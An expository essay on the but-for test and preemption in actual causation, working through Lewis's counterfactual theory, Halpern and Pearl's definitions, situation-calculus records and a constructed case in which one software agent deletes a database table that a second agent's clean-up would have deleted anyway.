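# Preemption and the but-for test: deciding which action caused an outcome when a backup would have produced it anyway

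## What the but-for test asks and when it fails

Under the but-for test, an action is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Lawyers use the test to decide what caused a harm, and philosophers and computer scientists have built definitions of causation around it. Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist. If the driver had stopped, the cyclist would have crossed unharmed, so running the light was a cause of the injury.

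The but-for test usually matches people's judgments about what caused an outcome. It fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) borrows an example from the legal literature in which two fires advance on a house and the first burns it down before the second arrives. The house would have burned down without the first fire, so the first fire fails the test. Yet many juries would call it the actual cause of the damage, and it is hard to see what else could be. This is preemption, in which one action or process produces an outcome and so stops another, the backup, from producing it.

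### Particular events and general tendencies

The but-for test is about actual causation, which holds between one particular event and one particular outcome. General causation is the tendency of one kind of event to cause another kind. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives "smoking causes lung cancer" as an example of a general claim, and uses David, whose thirty years of heavy smoking caused him to get cancer last year, as an example of actual causation.

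The general claim that fires burn down houses doesn't settle which of two fires burned down a particular house, because it is equally true of both. Halpern and Pearl distinguish general from actual causation partly in terms of time. General causation is forward-looking and concerns whether changing one thing could change another, while actual causation is backward-looking and concerns whether a particular event caused another, given the facts of the case.

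General claims are also ambiguous for reasons that have little to do with causation. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that "events of this kind cause events of that kind" has at least three readings. It may mean that some event of the first kind causes one of the second, that every event of the second kind has a cause of the first kind, or that every event of the first kind has an effect of the second. Lewis therefore set general claims aside and analysed particular cases.

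### From Hume's sentence to Lewis's definition

The idea behind the but-for test dates back to at least 1748, when David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He then added, as if restating the definition, that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed."

Hume's first definition is about regularity, or what generally follows what, while his second is about what would have happened in this one case had something been different. Philosophers mostly developed the first until Lewis (1973) took up the second in *Causation*. He objected, among other things, that regularity theories mishandle backups. On a typical modern regularity theory, a cause is any member of a minimal set of actual conditions that together guarantee the effect, given the laws of nature. But the second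 fire, together with the dry timber and the direction of the wind, also guarantees a burned house, so the theory seems to count the backup as a cause.

Lewis needed an account of statements about what would have happened, which philosophers call counterfactuals. He compared possible worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true, leaving aside impossible A's, when some world with both A and C is closer to actuality than any world with A and without C. He then defined causal dependence between two distinct events. Event *e* depends causally on event *c* when two counterfactuals hold:

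- if *c* had occurred, *e* would have occurred;
- if *c* had not occurred, *e* would not have occurred.

When both events occurred, the first line is automatically true, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. That leaves only the second line, which is the but-for test.

The definition needs two conditions to avoid absurd results. First, the events must be distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example that you would not have written "Larry" had you not written "rr", but writing "rr" did not cause you to write "Larry". Second, the counterfactuals must not rely on reasoning from a change in an event to a change in its earlier causes. A falling barometer does not cause a storm, though one might reason that if the barometer had stayed up, the air pressure must have been high, and so no storm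 would have come. Lewis called this reasoning backtracking and disallowed it. Under his rule, we suppose instead that the earlier weather was the same and the barometer stayed up because it failed. His treatment of preemption depends on this rule.

The test also counts everything an outcome depends on as *a* cause, without singling out *the* cause. Lewis accepted this. If your flowers die while you are away, the test counts the Queen's failure to water them as a cause just as much as the gardener's. There is a long-running dispute over whether to exclude some of these causes. Preemption creates the opposite problem, because the test leaves out a real cause.

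### The bottle in three variables

The standard example of preemption comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock shatters the bottle just before Billy's arrives. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle.

A causal model makes the test mechanical. It is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. The simplest model of the story has three:

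- ST is 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not;
- BT is 1 if Billy throws and 0 if he does not;
- BS is 1 if the bottle shatters and 0 if it does not.

Circumstances outside the model fix ST and BT, and in the story both are 1. The bottle's equation is BS = ST ∨ BT, which means the bottle breaks if Suzy or Billy throws. Because each variable is 0 or 1, BS equals the larger of ST and BT.

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left and never the reverse. If a passer-by smashes the bottle with a hammer, that does not mean anyone threw a rock.

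To ask what would have happened, one performs an intervention: set a variable to a chosen value, discard its own equation, and let the remaining equations determine the rest. Halpern's formal version of the test follows directly. Write M for the model, u for the outside circumstances, and φ for the outcome. Then X = x is a but-for cause of φ if X = x and φ both hold in fact, and there is some other value x′ for which

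(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ

This means that if we set X to x′ in that model and those circumstances, the outcome does not occur. Here are all the interventions that matter for the bottle.

| Intervention | ST | BT | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 and BT ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either Suzy's or Billy's throw alone is set to 0, the bottle still breaks, so the but-for test counts neither throw as a cause. The bottle survives only if both throws are removed. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026), which still treats Billy and Suzy as the canonical case, likewise finds only joint but-for causes in the story.

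The but-for test's failure does not come from the notation. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) instead uses recorded sequences of actions and replaces the action being tested with a no-op, a dummy action that changes nothing. It proves that the effect may still be present at the end, even when the altered sequence could really have happened.

A causal model already contains causal information. Halpern (2018) argues in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that this does not make the procedure circular, because the equations express only the effects of interventions, and people usually agree on those. For example, everyone agrees that either rock would break the bottle but wants to know which one did.

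The three-variable model can't show whether Suzy or Billy was the cause, because swapping them in its equation changes nothing. The same equation would also describe two rocks that landed at the same instant. Halpern and Pearl conclude that a model can show it was Suzy and not Billy only if it contains a variable whose value depends on which of them did it, so they add variables for whose rock hits. In court, a prosecutor who wants to show that one gunman and not another fired the fatal shot likewise brings evidence of which side the bullet entered from.

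### Four kinds of redundancy

Preemption is a kind of redundant causation. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) defines two events as redundant causes of a third when all three occur, either of the first two would have been enough without the other, and the third would not have occurred without at least one of them. This definition leaves open which of the two, if either, caused the third. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that the but-for test fails in all such cases because changing any one candidate cause doesn't change the outcome. But the cases differ in what happens to the backup, and a repair to the test that works for one may not work for another.

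In early preemption, something stops the backup well before the outcome. For example, two assassins aim at a dictator, having agreed that one of them will shoot. The second sees the first pull her trigger and holds his fire, and the dictator dies. If she had not fired, he would have, and the dictator would have died anyway.

In late preemption, the backup is still under way when the outcome occurs, and it fails only because the outcome has already happened. In the rock-throwing example, nothing interferes with Billy's rock in flight, but the bottle is already broken when his rock arrives.

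Trumping is a stranger kind of preemption. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers hear both orders and advance. Since soldiers obey the superior officer, they advance because of the major's order, and the sergeant's makes no difference. Yet if the major had kept quiet, they would have advanced on the sergeant's order. Lewis (2004) used this case in *Causation as Influence* to show that a backup need not be interrupted. For all anyone knows, the sergeant's order travels all the way through each soldier's ears and brain, just as the major's does.

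Jonathan Schaffer, who first described trumping, gave an example in which, by a law of magic, the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts the day's first spell at noon, to turn a prince into a frog. Morgana casts the same spell at six, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. On Schaffer's view, Merlin's spell caused the transformation because it was the first cast that day.

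Not everyone agrees that this is a separate kind of case. Bernstein, in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, asks how the mechanism would work in a safe that locks at midnight in response to the day's first command. If the safe selects the first command as soon as it arrives, it in effect disables the second, and the case is early preemption. If it checks at midnight which command came first, both have run to completion, and the case is a form of overdetermination. This seems right for safes, which have circuits to inspect, but less clearly so for a magical law with no steps between the spell and the frog. Judgements about such a law may not deserve much weight, however.

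In symmetric overdetermination, neither event is a backup for the other. Suppose an arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest and lightning strikes a tree, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The equation is the same as for the bottle, with lightning and match in place of the two throws, so again neither event passes the but-for test. But the test is much less clearly wrong here. Some people call both events causes, others say that only the pair is a cause, and Halpern's successive definitions differ on the question. Lewis thought such cases useless for testing a theory because he had no firm opinion about them. Opinions about preemption are firm, so those cases can show that a theory is wrong.

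### A chain of dependence

Lewis first repaired the but-for test by applying it in steps. A causal chain is a sequence of actual events in which each event after the first depends causally on the one before it. One event is a cause of another if a causal chain leads from the first to the second, even if the second does not depend directly on the first.

The assassins show how this works. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) gives the equations for the standard form of early preemption, and they fit the story well. Let C be 1 if the first assassin fires, A be 1 if the second is in place and willing, D be 1 if her bullet is in the air, B be 1 if he fires, and E be 1 if the dictator dies. Then:

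- C = 1 and A = 1
- D = C
- B = ¬C ∧ A (he fires only if she does not)
- E = D ∨ B

In fact D = 1, B = 0 and E = 1. If C is set to 0, D becomes 0 but B becomes 1, so E is still 1 and the but-for test does not count her shot as a cause. But each step between her shot and the death passes the test. Her bullet depends on her firing, since setting C to 0 makes D equal to 0. The death depends on her bullet, since if D is set to 0 while C stays at 1, he has already held his fire, so B stays at 0 and E becomes 0. Her shot is a cause of the death because this chain of dependence connects them.

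No such chain starts from the second assassin, because nothing that happened in the model depended on his presence. If we set A to 0, B is still 0 and D is still 1, so the dictator still dies.

For the second step, the right supposition is that she fired and the bullet somehow failed in mid-flight, when it was too late for him to step in. Someone might object that if her bullet had not been in the air, she must not have fired, and so he would have. That reasoning is the backtracking that Lewis ruled out with the barometer.

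The method needs an intermediate event that occurs once the backup has been stopped but before the two routes to the outcome join. There is plenty of time between those points in the assassin case, but none in the rock case.

When Suzy's rock is a foot from the bottle, its being there depends on her throw, so the first step in the chain of dependence holds. The second step fails because, if her rock were removed at that point, Billy's rock, close behind, would break the bottle. Choosing a point closer to the bottle does not help, because only the shattering itself stops Billy's rock from breaking the bottle. Halpern and Pearl reach the same result with a model that tracks the bottle from moment to moment. If the bottle had still been intact at the moment when Suzy's rock in fact broke it, Billy's rock would have broken it at the next. The chain therefore breaks between those two moments,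 because the bottle's being broken at the later one does not depend on its being broken at the earlier one.

Lewis considered defining the outcome by its exact timing, but found that this counts too many things as causes. If the slightly later shattering that Billy's rock would have produced is a different outcome, then the actual shattering does depend on Suzy's throw, and no chain is needed. But consider Boddie, who eats a large dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The full stomach slows the poison, so he dies a little later than he otherwise would have. If any shift in timing makes for a different death, then eating dinner was a cause of his death, which nobody believes. One could be strict about timing for Suzy and relaxed about it for Boddie, but that would require a rule for when to be strict, and Lewis had none to offer.

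I think an example from Halpern and Pearl is more damaging still, because it leaves no difference in timing to appeal to. The bottle broke, so Joe could not drink his favourite chocolate cocktail from it on Tuesday night. Suzy's throw caused that as well, but without her throw Joe would have missed his cocktail on the same night and in the same way.

Chains have a drawback even where they work, because they make causation transitive. If *c* causes *d* and *d* causes *e*, then *c* causes *e*. In Hall's counterexample, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and so walks on unhurt. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the walking on, but it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused him to walk on. Lewis held that it did, and that people who deny it are thinking of what boulders generally do to hikers. Halpern and Pearl give up transitivity instead. Lewis later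 tried to handle the rocks with another notion, quasi-dependence, but eventually abandoned it.

### What a repair must deliver

Loosening the but-for test so that it counts Suzy's throw as a cause also makes it count Billy's. If we suppose that Billy never threw, whether the bottle breaks depends entirely on Suzy, but if we suppose instead that Suzy never threw, it depends entirely on Billy. The three-variable model gives no basis for allowing only the first supposition, because its equation treats the two throws alike. The unmodified test correctly rules out Billy's throw as a cause, but it also wrongly rules out Suzy's.

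The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 2021 argument by Northcott that preemption does not refute the identification of causation with counterfactual dependence. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* objects more broadly to disqualifying a definition because it clashes with intuition on a handful of examples. That objection is reasonable for trumping, or for the match and the lightning, where intuitions are less stable, but it has much less force for the rocks. Lewis wrote in the *Postscripts* that an analysis which gets preemption wrong is "in bad trouble", and Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, still motivate their definition with the verdict that Suzy's throw is a cause of the shattering and Billy's is not.

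## Setting up the test: the record of actions, the outcome and the replacement

To apply the but-for test to a sequence of actions, an investigator has to decide what goes into the record, what replaces the action under test, whether the other actions stay as they were, and how precisely to describe the outcome. Any of these decisions can change the verdict.

In a constructed case, two software agents, A and B, work on a company's database. At 10:02, A deletes the customer table by mistake. B is due to clean up the database a few minutes later, and the clean-up would have deleted the table anyway.

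| Step | Time | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | A connects to the database |
| 2 | 10:01 | A opens a log file |
| 3 | 10:02 | A deletes the customer table |
| 4 | 10:04 | B connects and lists the tables |
| 5 | 10:05 | B's clean-up |
| 6 | 10:06 | A closes the log file |

Step 5 has two versions. In the stand-down version, B checks the list and deletes the table only if the table is on it. The table is missing from the list, so B does nothing. In the command version, B's script sends a delete command without checking the list. In both versions, A deleted the table and B was the backup.

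### Actions, preconditions and facts

Computer scientists often write such records in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. Hopkins and Pearl explain it plainly in *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus*. A situation is a history, made up of a starting state, S0, and the actions performed since. The term do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. A fluent is a fact that can differ from one situation to the next, such as whether the table exists.

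For each fluent, a rule gives its value after any action. The rule for the table is:

Exists(do(a, s)) ≡ Exists(s) ∧ a does not delete the table

No action in this example creates a table, so the table exists after an action if and only if it existed before and the action does not delete it. Each action also has a precondition, a condition that must hold for the action to be possible. An agent can delete a table only while connected to the database, and it can close a log file only if the file is open. A record is executable if every action in it was possible when it was taken.

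These rules don't determine what anyone will do. In Hopkins and Pearl's firing-squad example, a rifleman can shoot once he has seen the captain's signal, but no rule makes him shoot, so the fact that he shot appears only in the record.

If deleting a table required the table to exist, B's command at step 5 would be impossible after A's deletion, and the command version would not be an executable record. Many databases have a command that deletes a table if it exists and otherwise does nothing, so we assume that both agents use that command.

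### Swapping one action for a no-op

*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* gives an exact definition of changing one step and nothing else. One record is a single-action counterfactual of another when:

- the two are identical up to some step;
- they contain different actions at that step;
- every other action is the same and occupies the same position.

The definition identifies actions by their positions because the same action may occur twice in a record. It allows any different action at the changed step, but the paper's tests use a no-op, which is always possible and has no effect. Whoever writes the model has to make sure of that. For example, if the database disconnects idle users after a minute, a pause has an effect, so the model must not let the no-op trigger the disconnection.

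The test replaces step 3 of the command version, A's deletion, with a no-op. A connects, opens its log file and does nothing. B then connects and sends its delete command, and A closes the log file. Every action is possible, and the table is still gone at the end, so A's deletion fails the but-for test.

The paper's Theorem 7.3 establishes that even when a no-op replaces a genuine cause, the outcome may remain and the record may still be executable. The paper identifies causes by a separate rule, which looks for the action that made the outcome true for the last time and the earlier actions that this one needed. A single record like the one above is enough to prove the theorem, which does not establish how often the but-for test fails.

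*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes*, an earlier paper by Khan and Soutchanski, contains such a record, in which two hackers attack a car. The second hacker takes control over the air, and the car's owner recovers it. The owner then drives to a junction where the first hacker is waiting and takes control by intercepting the signal from the key. Finally, the second hacker repeats the over-the-air attack, but the car is already hacked. If we delete the first hacker's attack from the record, the repeated attack succeeds, and the car still ends up hacked.

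### When the swap makes a later action impossible

Removing an action can also make later actions impossible. If a no-op replaces step 1, A is never connected and can't delete the table at step 3. If a no-op replaces step 2, the log file is never open and A can't close it at step 6. Both altered records are non-executable, but the log file had nothing to do with the loss of the table.

If removing an action makes the record non-executable, that is poor evidence that the action caused the outcome. Khan and Soutchanski first try a rule under which an outcome depends on an action if removing the action either removes the outcome or makes the record non-executable. They reject the rule because an irrelevant action may be needed only for another irrelevant action. For example, a log file must be opened before it can be closed, even if neither action affects the outcome.

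Under their improved rule, we remove the action and every later action that becomes impossible without it, then check the outcome. Removing step 2, opening the log file, also removes step 6, but the table is still deleted, so step 2 fails the test. Removing step 1, A's connecting to the database, also removes step 3. In the stand-down version, the table then survives, provided B still does nothing, so step 1 passes.

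Removing one action from the record can force the removal of others. In a longer version of the car story, the owner installs a security patch before driving to the junction, and after the first hacker's attack, a command erases the patch. Without the drive, the car is out of the first hacker's range, so his attack is impossible. The erase command is also impossible because it works only on a hacked car. The second hacker's repeated attack then fails because the patch is still in place. The remaining actions leave the owner in control of the car, so the outcome depends on the drive.

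Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, filter out impossible actions in much the same way, but they remove a whole opening stretch of the record at once. They define the cause as the shortest opening stretch for which the outcome holds from the end of the stretch onwards, and the remaining actions that are still possible without the stretch do not produce the outcome.

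This gives an odd result for the command version. Removing steps 1 to 3 does not prevent the deletion, because B can still connect and delete the table. Removing steps 1 to 4 does prevent it, because B's delete command cannot run without a connection, so the filter discards it. The cause therefore includes B's connecting to the database but not B's delete command. Liu and Belle find the same oddity in an example with a robot that picks up and drops objects, and they acknowledge that counterfactual accounts struggle with preemption. Filtering keeps the altered record executable, but it can also disable a backup by accident, which makes an action appear to matter because the backup needed it.

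### What to put in place of the action

A no-op is the natural replacement when the question is what would have happened without the action. Lewis explains why a replacement closer to the original won't work. The smallest change that removes A's deletion may leave a nearly identical deletion a second later, with nearly identical effects, so hardly any action would pass the test. Lewis says that people actually imagine the cause "completely and cleanly excised from history".

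Suppose we count an action as a cause if some alternative to it would have avoided the outcome. Then almost any harmless action is a cause if the agent could have prevented the harm instead. For example, A opened a log file at step 2, but it could have locked the customer table against deletion. The table would have survived, so opening the log file counts as a cause of its loss. If we instead require that every alternative would have avoided the outcome, A's deletion doesn't count as a cause even when B is absent, because A could have deleted the table slightly later. We therefore need to restrict the alternatives, and the simplest way is to allow only the no-op.

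Another restriction is to allow only the action the agent should have taken as the replacement. If A was told to delete a test copy of the table, the replacement is to delete the test copy. This shows whether the mistake made a difference, which is often what people want to know after a failure. But the result depends on a judgement about what the right action was. If someone thinks a careful agent would have locked the table at step 2, the harmless log file counts as a cause again.

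When the agent is a language model, its choices are partly random, so another option is to let it choose again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes software that returns an agent to the exact state it was in before a step and draws a new action from the same policy (the same model, instructions and history). The software then runs the agent forward many times and measures how often the bad outcome occurs. It can also force a particular action. Shah contrasts redrawing with AgenTracer, which substitutes a corrected action.

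A fresh draw measures something different from a no-op. Suppose B is absent and A, given the same state at step 3, would delete the table in 90 runs out of 100. Redrawing the step lowers the chance of losing the table only from 100% to 90%, while a no-op lowers it to zero. The small drop from redrawing means that A was very likely to delete the table in that state, which helps in deciding whether to blame bad luck or the model. It doesn't measure how much the deletion mattered, because the drop shrinks as the agent does harm more reliably.

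#### When doing nothing is harmful

A no-op changes no facts directly, but time still passes. If things are getting worse on their own, doing nothing is a choice with bad consequences, and a mistaken action may look acceptable when compared with it.

The nuclear plant example in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* illustrates this with numbers. A coolant pipe has burst and the cooling system has failed. The core heats up by 100 degrees a second with both faults, 35 with only the burst pipe, and 55 with only the failed cooling system. It reaches 1,400 degrees at 26 seconds, when someone fixes the pipe.

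Suppose the example runs ten seconds longer and there is time for only one repair. The outcome is that the core is above 1,900 degrees at the end.

| Action at 26 seconds | Temperature at 36 seconds | Above 1,900? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the pipe (what happened) | 1,950 | Yes |
| Do nothing | 2,400 | Yes |
| Fix the cooling system | 1,750 | No |

If we replace the pipe repair with a no-op, the core still passes 1,900 degrees, so fixing the pipe is not a but-for cause of that outcome. But the core would have stayed below 1,900 degrees if the cooling system had been repaired instead, so fixing the pipe is a but-for cause when compared with that better repair. Both verdicts are correct because they compare the action with different alternatives. The same problem arises with a doctor who gives the weaker of two drugs, or with any agent whose job is to stop something already under way. In such cases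 the investigator should name the alternative when reporting the verdict.

### Whether the other agents react

The single-action counterfactual is simple because it keeps every other action in place, but it can make the other agents behave strangely. In the stand-down version, B does nothing because the table is missing from its list. If we replace A's deletion with a no-op and keep the rest of the record fixed, B finds the table on its list and still does nothing, which its own program would not have done. The altered record is still executable, since B can always do nothing.

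The alternative is to let B respond to the new circumstances. B then finds the table and deletes it. The verdict on A depends on which method we use and on which version of step 5 is in the record:

| B's recorded action at step 5 | Other actions fixed | B reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Stood down | Table survives; A's deletion passes | B deletes it; A's deletion fails |
| Sent a delete command | B's command deletes it; A's deletion fails | B deletes it; A's deletion fails |

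The first row has the same structure as the two assassins, one of whom holds his fire when he sees the other shoot. Hopkins and Pearl give another example, in which a man sets his alarm clock before bed. His wife later goes to set it for the same time, finds that he has already done so, and leaves it alone. If she can react to finding the alarm unset, it would have gone off without him, so his setting it fails the test, even though it seems clear that he caused it to go off.

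Hopkins and Pearl show how to build reactions into the situation calculus. They start from a list of possible actions, which can be longer than the record of what was done, then try each action in order and skip any that is impossible. For the stand-down version, the list of possible actions would include a deletion by B at step 5, with the precondition that the table was on B's list at step 4. This deletion is skipped in the actual run, but without A's deletion it becomes possible and B performs it. The investigator can also force an action regardless of its precondition, such as making a rifleman shoot even though the captain never gave the signal.

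A record of what happened doesn't include the actions that would have happened otherwise. To find out what B would have done, someone has to read B's program or run B again. Shah's software takes the second approach and has the agent choose every action after the changed step again. This avoids the strange behaviour of a fixed record, but the results can mislead when the agent's choices are random. Redrawing step 2, where A opens the log file, also redraws step 3, where A deletes the table, and in some runs A won't delete it. Opening the log file then seems to have affected the table, although it only came before the deletion.

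Neither method is right for every purpose. A company deciding whether better controls on A alone would have saved the table should let B react, because B would have reacted. If the question is who deleted the table, keeping the record fixed gives the expected answer in the stand-down version, but partly by luck. If B's programmer had left out the check, the script would have sent its command regardless, and A's deletion would have failed the test. Yet whether B checks first seems irrelevant to whether A deleted the table at 10:02, before B had connected. Keeping the record fixed therefore doesn't solve the problem of preemption in general.

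### "Deleted" or "deleted at 10:02"

So far we have defined the outcome as the table being gone when the record ends. If a no-op replaces A's deletion in the command version, the table is deleted at 10:05 rather than 10:02, so we could define the outcome as "deleted at 10:02" instead. This gives the verdicts we wanted. A's deletion passes the test, and B's command fails it because the table would have been deleted at 10:02 with or without B.

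The description of the outcome has to take some account of timing. The hanging of the outlaw Ned Kelly was obviously a cause of his death, even though he would have died eventually without it. Lewis considers the claim that nothing causes death, since everyone dies sooner or later. That claim describes the outcome only as "dies at some time", which is too coarse for the but-for test to be of any use.

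Hopkins and Pearl add that it matters whether the outcome is an event or a lasting condition. Suppose a man blows out a candle that has five minutes of wax left. He caused the candle to go out, but they think he did not cause the room to be dark an hour later, because the candle would have burned out by then anyway. A heart attack may explain a man's death, but it would be strange to say in the year 3000 that he is dead because of it. If the company's rules would have erased the customer table at the end of the month, A's mistake explains why the table disappeared when it did, but arguably not why it is missing a year later. People seem to apply the but-for test more strictly to lasting conditions, where a backup counts against the first cause.

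Lewis nevertheless gives two reasons against always defining the outcome by its exact time and manner. One is that people don't ordinarily think of events this way. When they say that a meeting started late, or that a deletion could have been delayed by a minute, they mean that the same event could have happened at a different time. It is inconsistent to say this and then insist, when asked about causes, that a moment's delay would have produced a different event.

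The other reason is that too many things become causes, as Boddie's dinner illustrated. The problem gets worse as the description of the outcome gets finer. A distant planet pulls very slightly on Suzy's rock and so changes exactly how the bottle shatters. Billy's rock does too, so it counts as a cause of that exact shattering, although it was supposed not to. If opening the log file delayed A's deletion by a few milliseconds, then opening it counts as a cause of the deletion at that exact millisecond.

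We might ignore differences this small, just as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. Lewis thinks this is reasonable but not enough. If two almost identical rocks arrive almost together, the difference Suzy's throw makes is also tiny, so we would ignore it too.

### Rain, fire and the difference between hastening and delaying

Defining the outcome by when it happens has another awkward consequence, which Bennett (1987) illustrates in *Event-causation* with a forest fire. Heavy rain falls in April, followed by two months of electrical storms. In June lightning sets the forest alight. Without the rain, it would have caught fire in May. If the outcome is a fire in June, it depends on the rain, so the rain caused the fire. Bennett says no theory should persuade us that delaying a fire, even by a minute, is causing one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, December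 rain postpones a January fire to February.

Hastening an event seems different from delaying it. We say that lightning caused a fire without asking whether the forest would have burned in some later year. Bennett concludes that people usually judge that something caused an event if it made the event happen earlier, but not if it delayed the event.

One could reply that the rain did cause the fire, and that saying so only sounds misleading. Bennett questions this reply using the case of a nurse whose treatment postpones a patient's stroke by a month. On this reply, "the treatment caused the stroke" is true but wrongly suggests that the nurse did harm. Bennett asks why it would suggest harm if it meant only that the treatment affected the stroke's timing. One possible answer is that things that affect timing mostly speed events up, but he thinks that is plainly false.

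If Bennett is right about hastening and delaying, the outcome should have a deadline instead of an exact time. The philosopher L. A. Paul proposed a definition along these lines, on which one event depends on another if, without the second, the first would have happened later or not at all. For the deletion, the question is whether the table would have been gone by 10:02. Without A's action it would not have been, so A passes. Without his dinner, Boddie would have died sooner, which still meets the deadline, so the dinner fails, as does the April rain.

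The deadline works well for these cases, but it fails in some exceptions that Bennett himself raised. In one, a massage dislodges a blood clot that would have killed a patient within ten minutes, but also sets off another process that kills him two hours later. The massage both delayed his death and caused it. Yet it fails the test with a deadline, because without the massage he would already have been dead. Bennett regarded such cases as unimportant complications. Lewis notes that Bennett later gave up the asymmetry between hastening and delaying, and Lewis and Paul came to prefer counting a change of timing in either direction.

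### Influence

Lewis's later theory tries to avoid choosing a single description of the outcome. Instead of asking only whether the outcome would have occurred without the cause, it looks at how changes in one would have changed the other. An alteration of an event is a version of it, or a close substitute for it, with an exact time and manner. *C* influences *E* when there is a substantial range of alterations of *C*, none too far from what actually happened, and a corresponding range of alterations of *E*, at least some of them different, such that:

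- if C₁ had occurred, E₁ would have occurred;
- if C₂ had occurred, E₂ would have occurred, and so on.

Lewis counts one event as a cause of another if a chain of influence connects them. He keeps the chain in his definition because a backup can be so effective that no change to the original cause would alter the final outcome, even though each step still influences the next.

Schaffer (2001) sums up influence as small changes in the cause producing big changes in the effect. For example, a sniper shoots someone while a dog barks in the distance. A slight change to the shot, such as aiming at another part of the body, would change the death a good deal, but a slight change to the bark would not.

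In the command version, A's deletion influences what happens to the table. If A had acted a minute earlier, the table would have disappeared a minute earlier, and if A had deleted only half the rows, the other half would have lasted until B's clean-up. Moving B's command by a minute, or limiting it to half the rows, would have changed nothing. The theory also covers the major and the sergeant. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, but a different order from the sergeant would have made no difference.

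The weak point is the phrase "none too far". If B's command had come at 10:01, B would have deleted the table, so B's command has some influence unless four minutes is too large a change to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this objection about Billy, who would have broken the bottle if he had thrown early enough, and notes that the theory needs some measure of distance between alterations. Lewis can reply that influence comes in degrees and that A has much more than B. This reply is plausible when the two deletions are three minutes apart, but less so when they are a fraction of a second apart.

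Influence also doesn't exclude the rain or the dinner as causes, since both affect when and how the outcome occurs. Lewis accepts that delaying an event can cause it. He suggests that people resist this because a delay usually prevents an earlier version of the event, and they assume that the same thing can't both prevent an event and cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia supports the common-sense view that the rain caused the delay but not the fire.

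An investigator may do better to let the harm determine how finely to describe the outcome. If the harm is that customers could not place orders between 10:02 and 10:05, then "no customer table at 10:03" is a suitable outcome, and A's deletion is a but-for cause of it even if B reacts. But if the harm is the permanent loss of the data, the three minutes are irrelevant. A's deletion would then pass the test under the description "deleted at 10:02" only because that description includes a detail that is not part of the harm.

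## Keeping some facts fixed while the action is removed

In the command version of the database case, A's deletion failed the but-for test even when every other action stayed fixed, because B's command would have deleted the table instead. But a fuller record would also include the fact that B's command deleted nothing, because it found no table. If we hold that fact fixed as well and remove A's action at 10:02, B's command still deletes nothing at 10:05, so the table survives and A's deletion passes the test.

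Halpern and Pearl built a definition of actual causation on this idea, and *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) says their account is still the most influential. They run the but-for test under a contingency, a setting of other variables that may differ from what would really have happened. In the two-fire case, suppose firefighters reach the house after the first fire arrives but before the second does. Under that contingency, the house would have survived without the first fire. The same is true under the contingency that nobody started the second fire.

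However, whether the house burns also depends on the second fire under the contingency that nobody started the first. Halpern and Pearl want to allow only contingencies that do not interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome. Their definition has gone through three versions because that rule is hard to state exactly.

### Three versions of one definition

Each version applies to a causal model M in circumstances u. The candidate cause is X = x, where X may be one variable or several, and the outcome is φ. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

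- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both occurred.
- AC2: The outcome depends on X under a permitted contingency.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller group of the variables in X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 requires that a cause contain nothing superfluous. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also meet the first two conditions, but AC3 rules out this combination because the sneeze is unnecessary.

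The versions differ in AC2. In the original version, which Halpern and Pearl published in 2001, we sort the model's variables into two groups. Z contains X and the variables that carry its effect to the outcome, and W contains the rest. Let z stand for the actual values of the variables in Z. AC2 requires some way of sorting the variables, some other value x′ for X, and some values w for W, such that:

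AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z

AC2(a) applies the but-for test under a contingency. When we set W to w, changing X must prevent the outcome. The values w need not be the actual ones, so we may suppose that Billy never threw. AC2(b) limits which values we may choose. If we set W to w but keep X at its actual value, the outcome must still occur, even when we return any of the variables in Z to their actual values. Otherwise the contingency has disturbed the process we are trying to test.

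The updated version, from 2005, keeps AC2(a) and makes the second part stricter:

AC2(bᵘ): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

The outcome must now occur even if we set only some of the variables in W to their contingency values and let the rest behave as usual. Halpern and Pearl added this requirement to handle a counterexample about a loaded gun, discussed below.

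Halpern simplified the definition in 2015. His modified version replaces both parts of AC2 with one:

AC2(aᵐ): there is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and a value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

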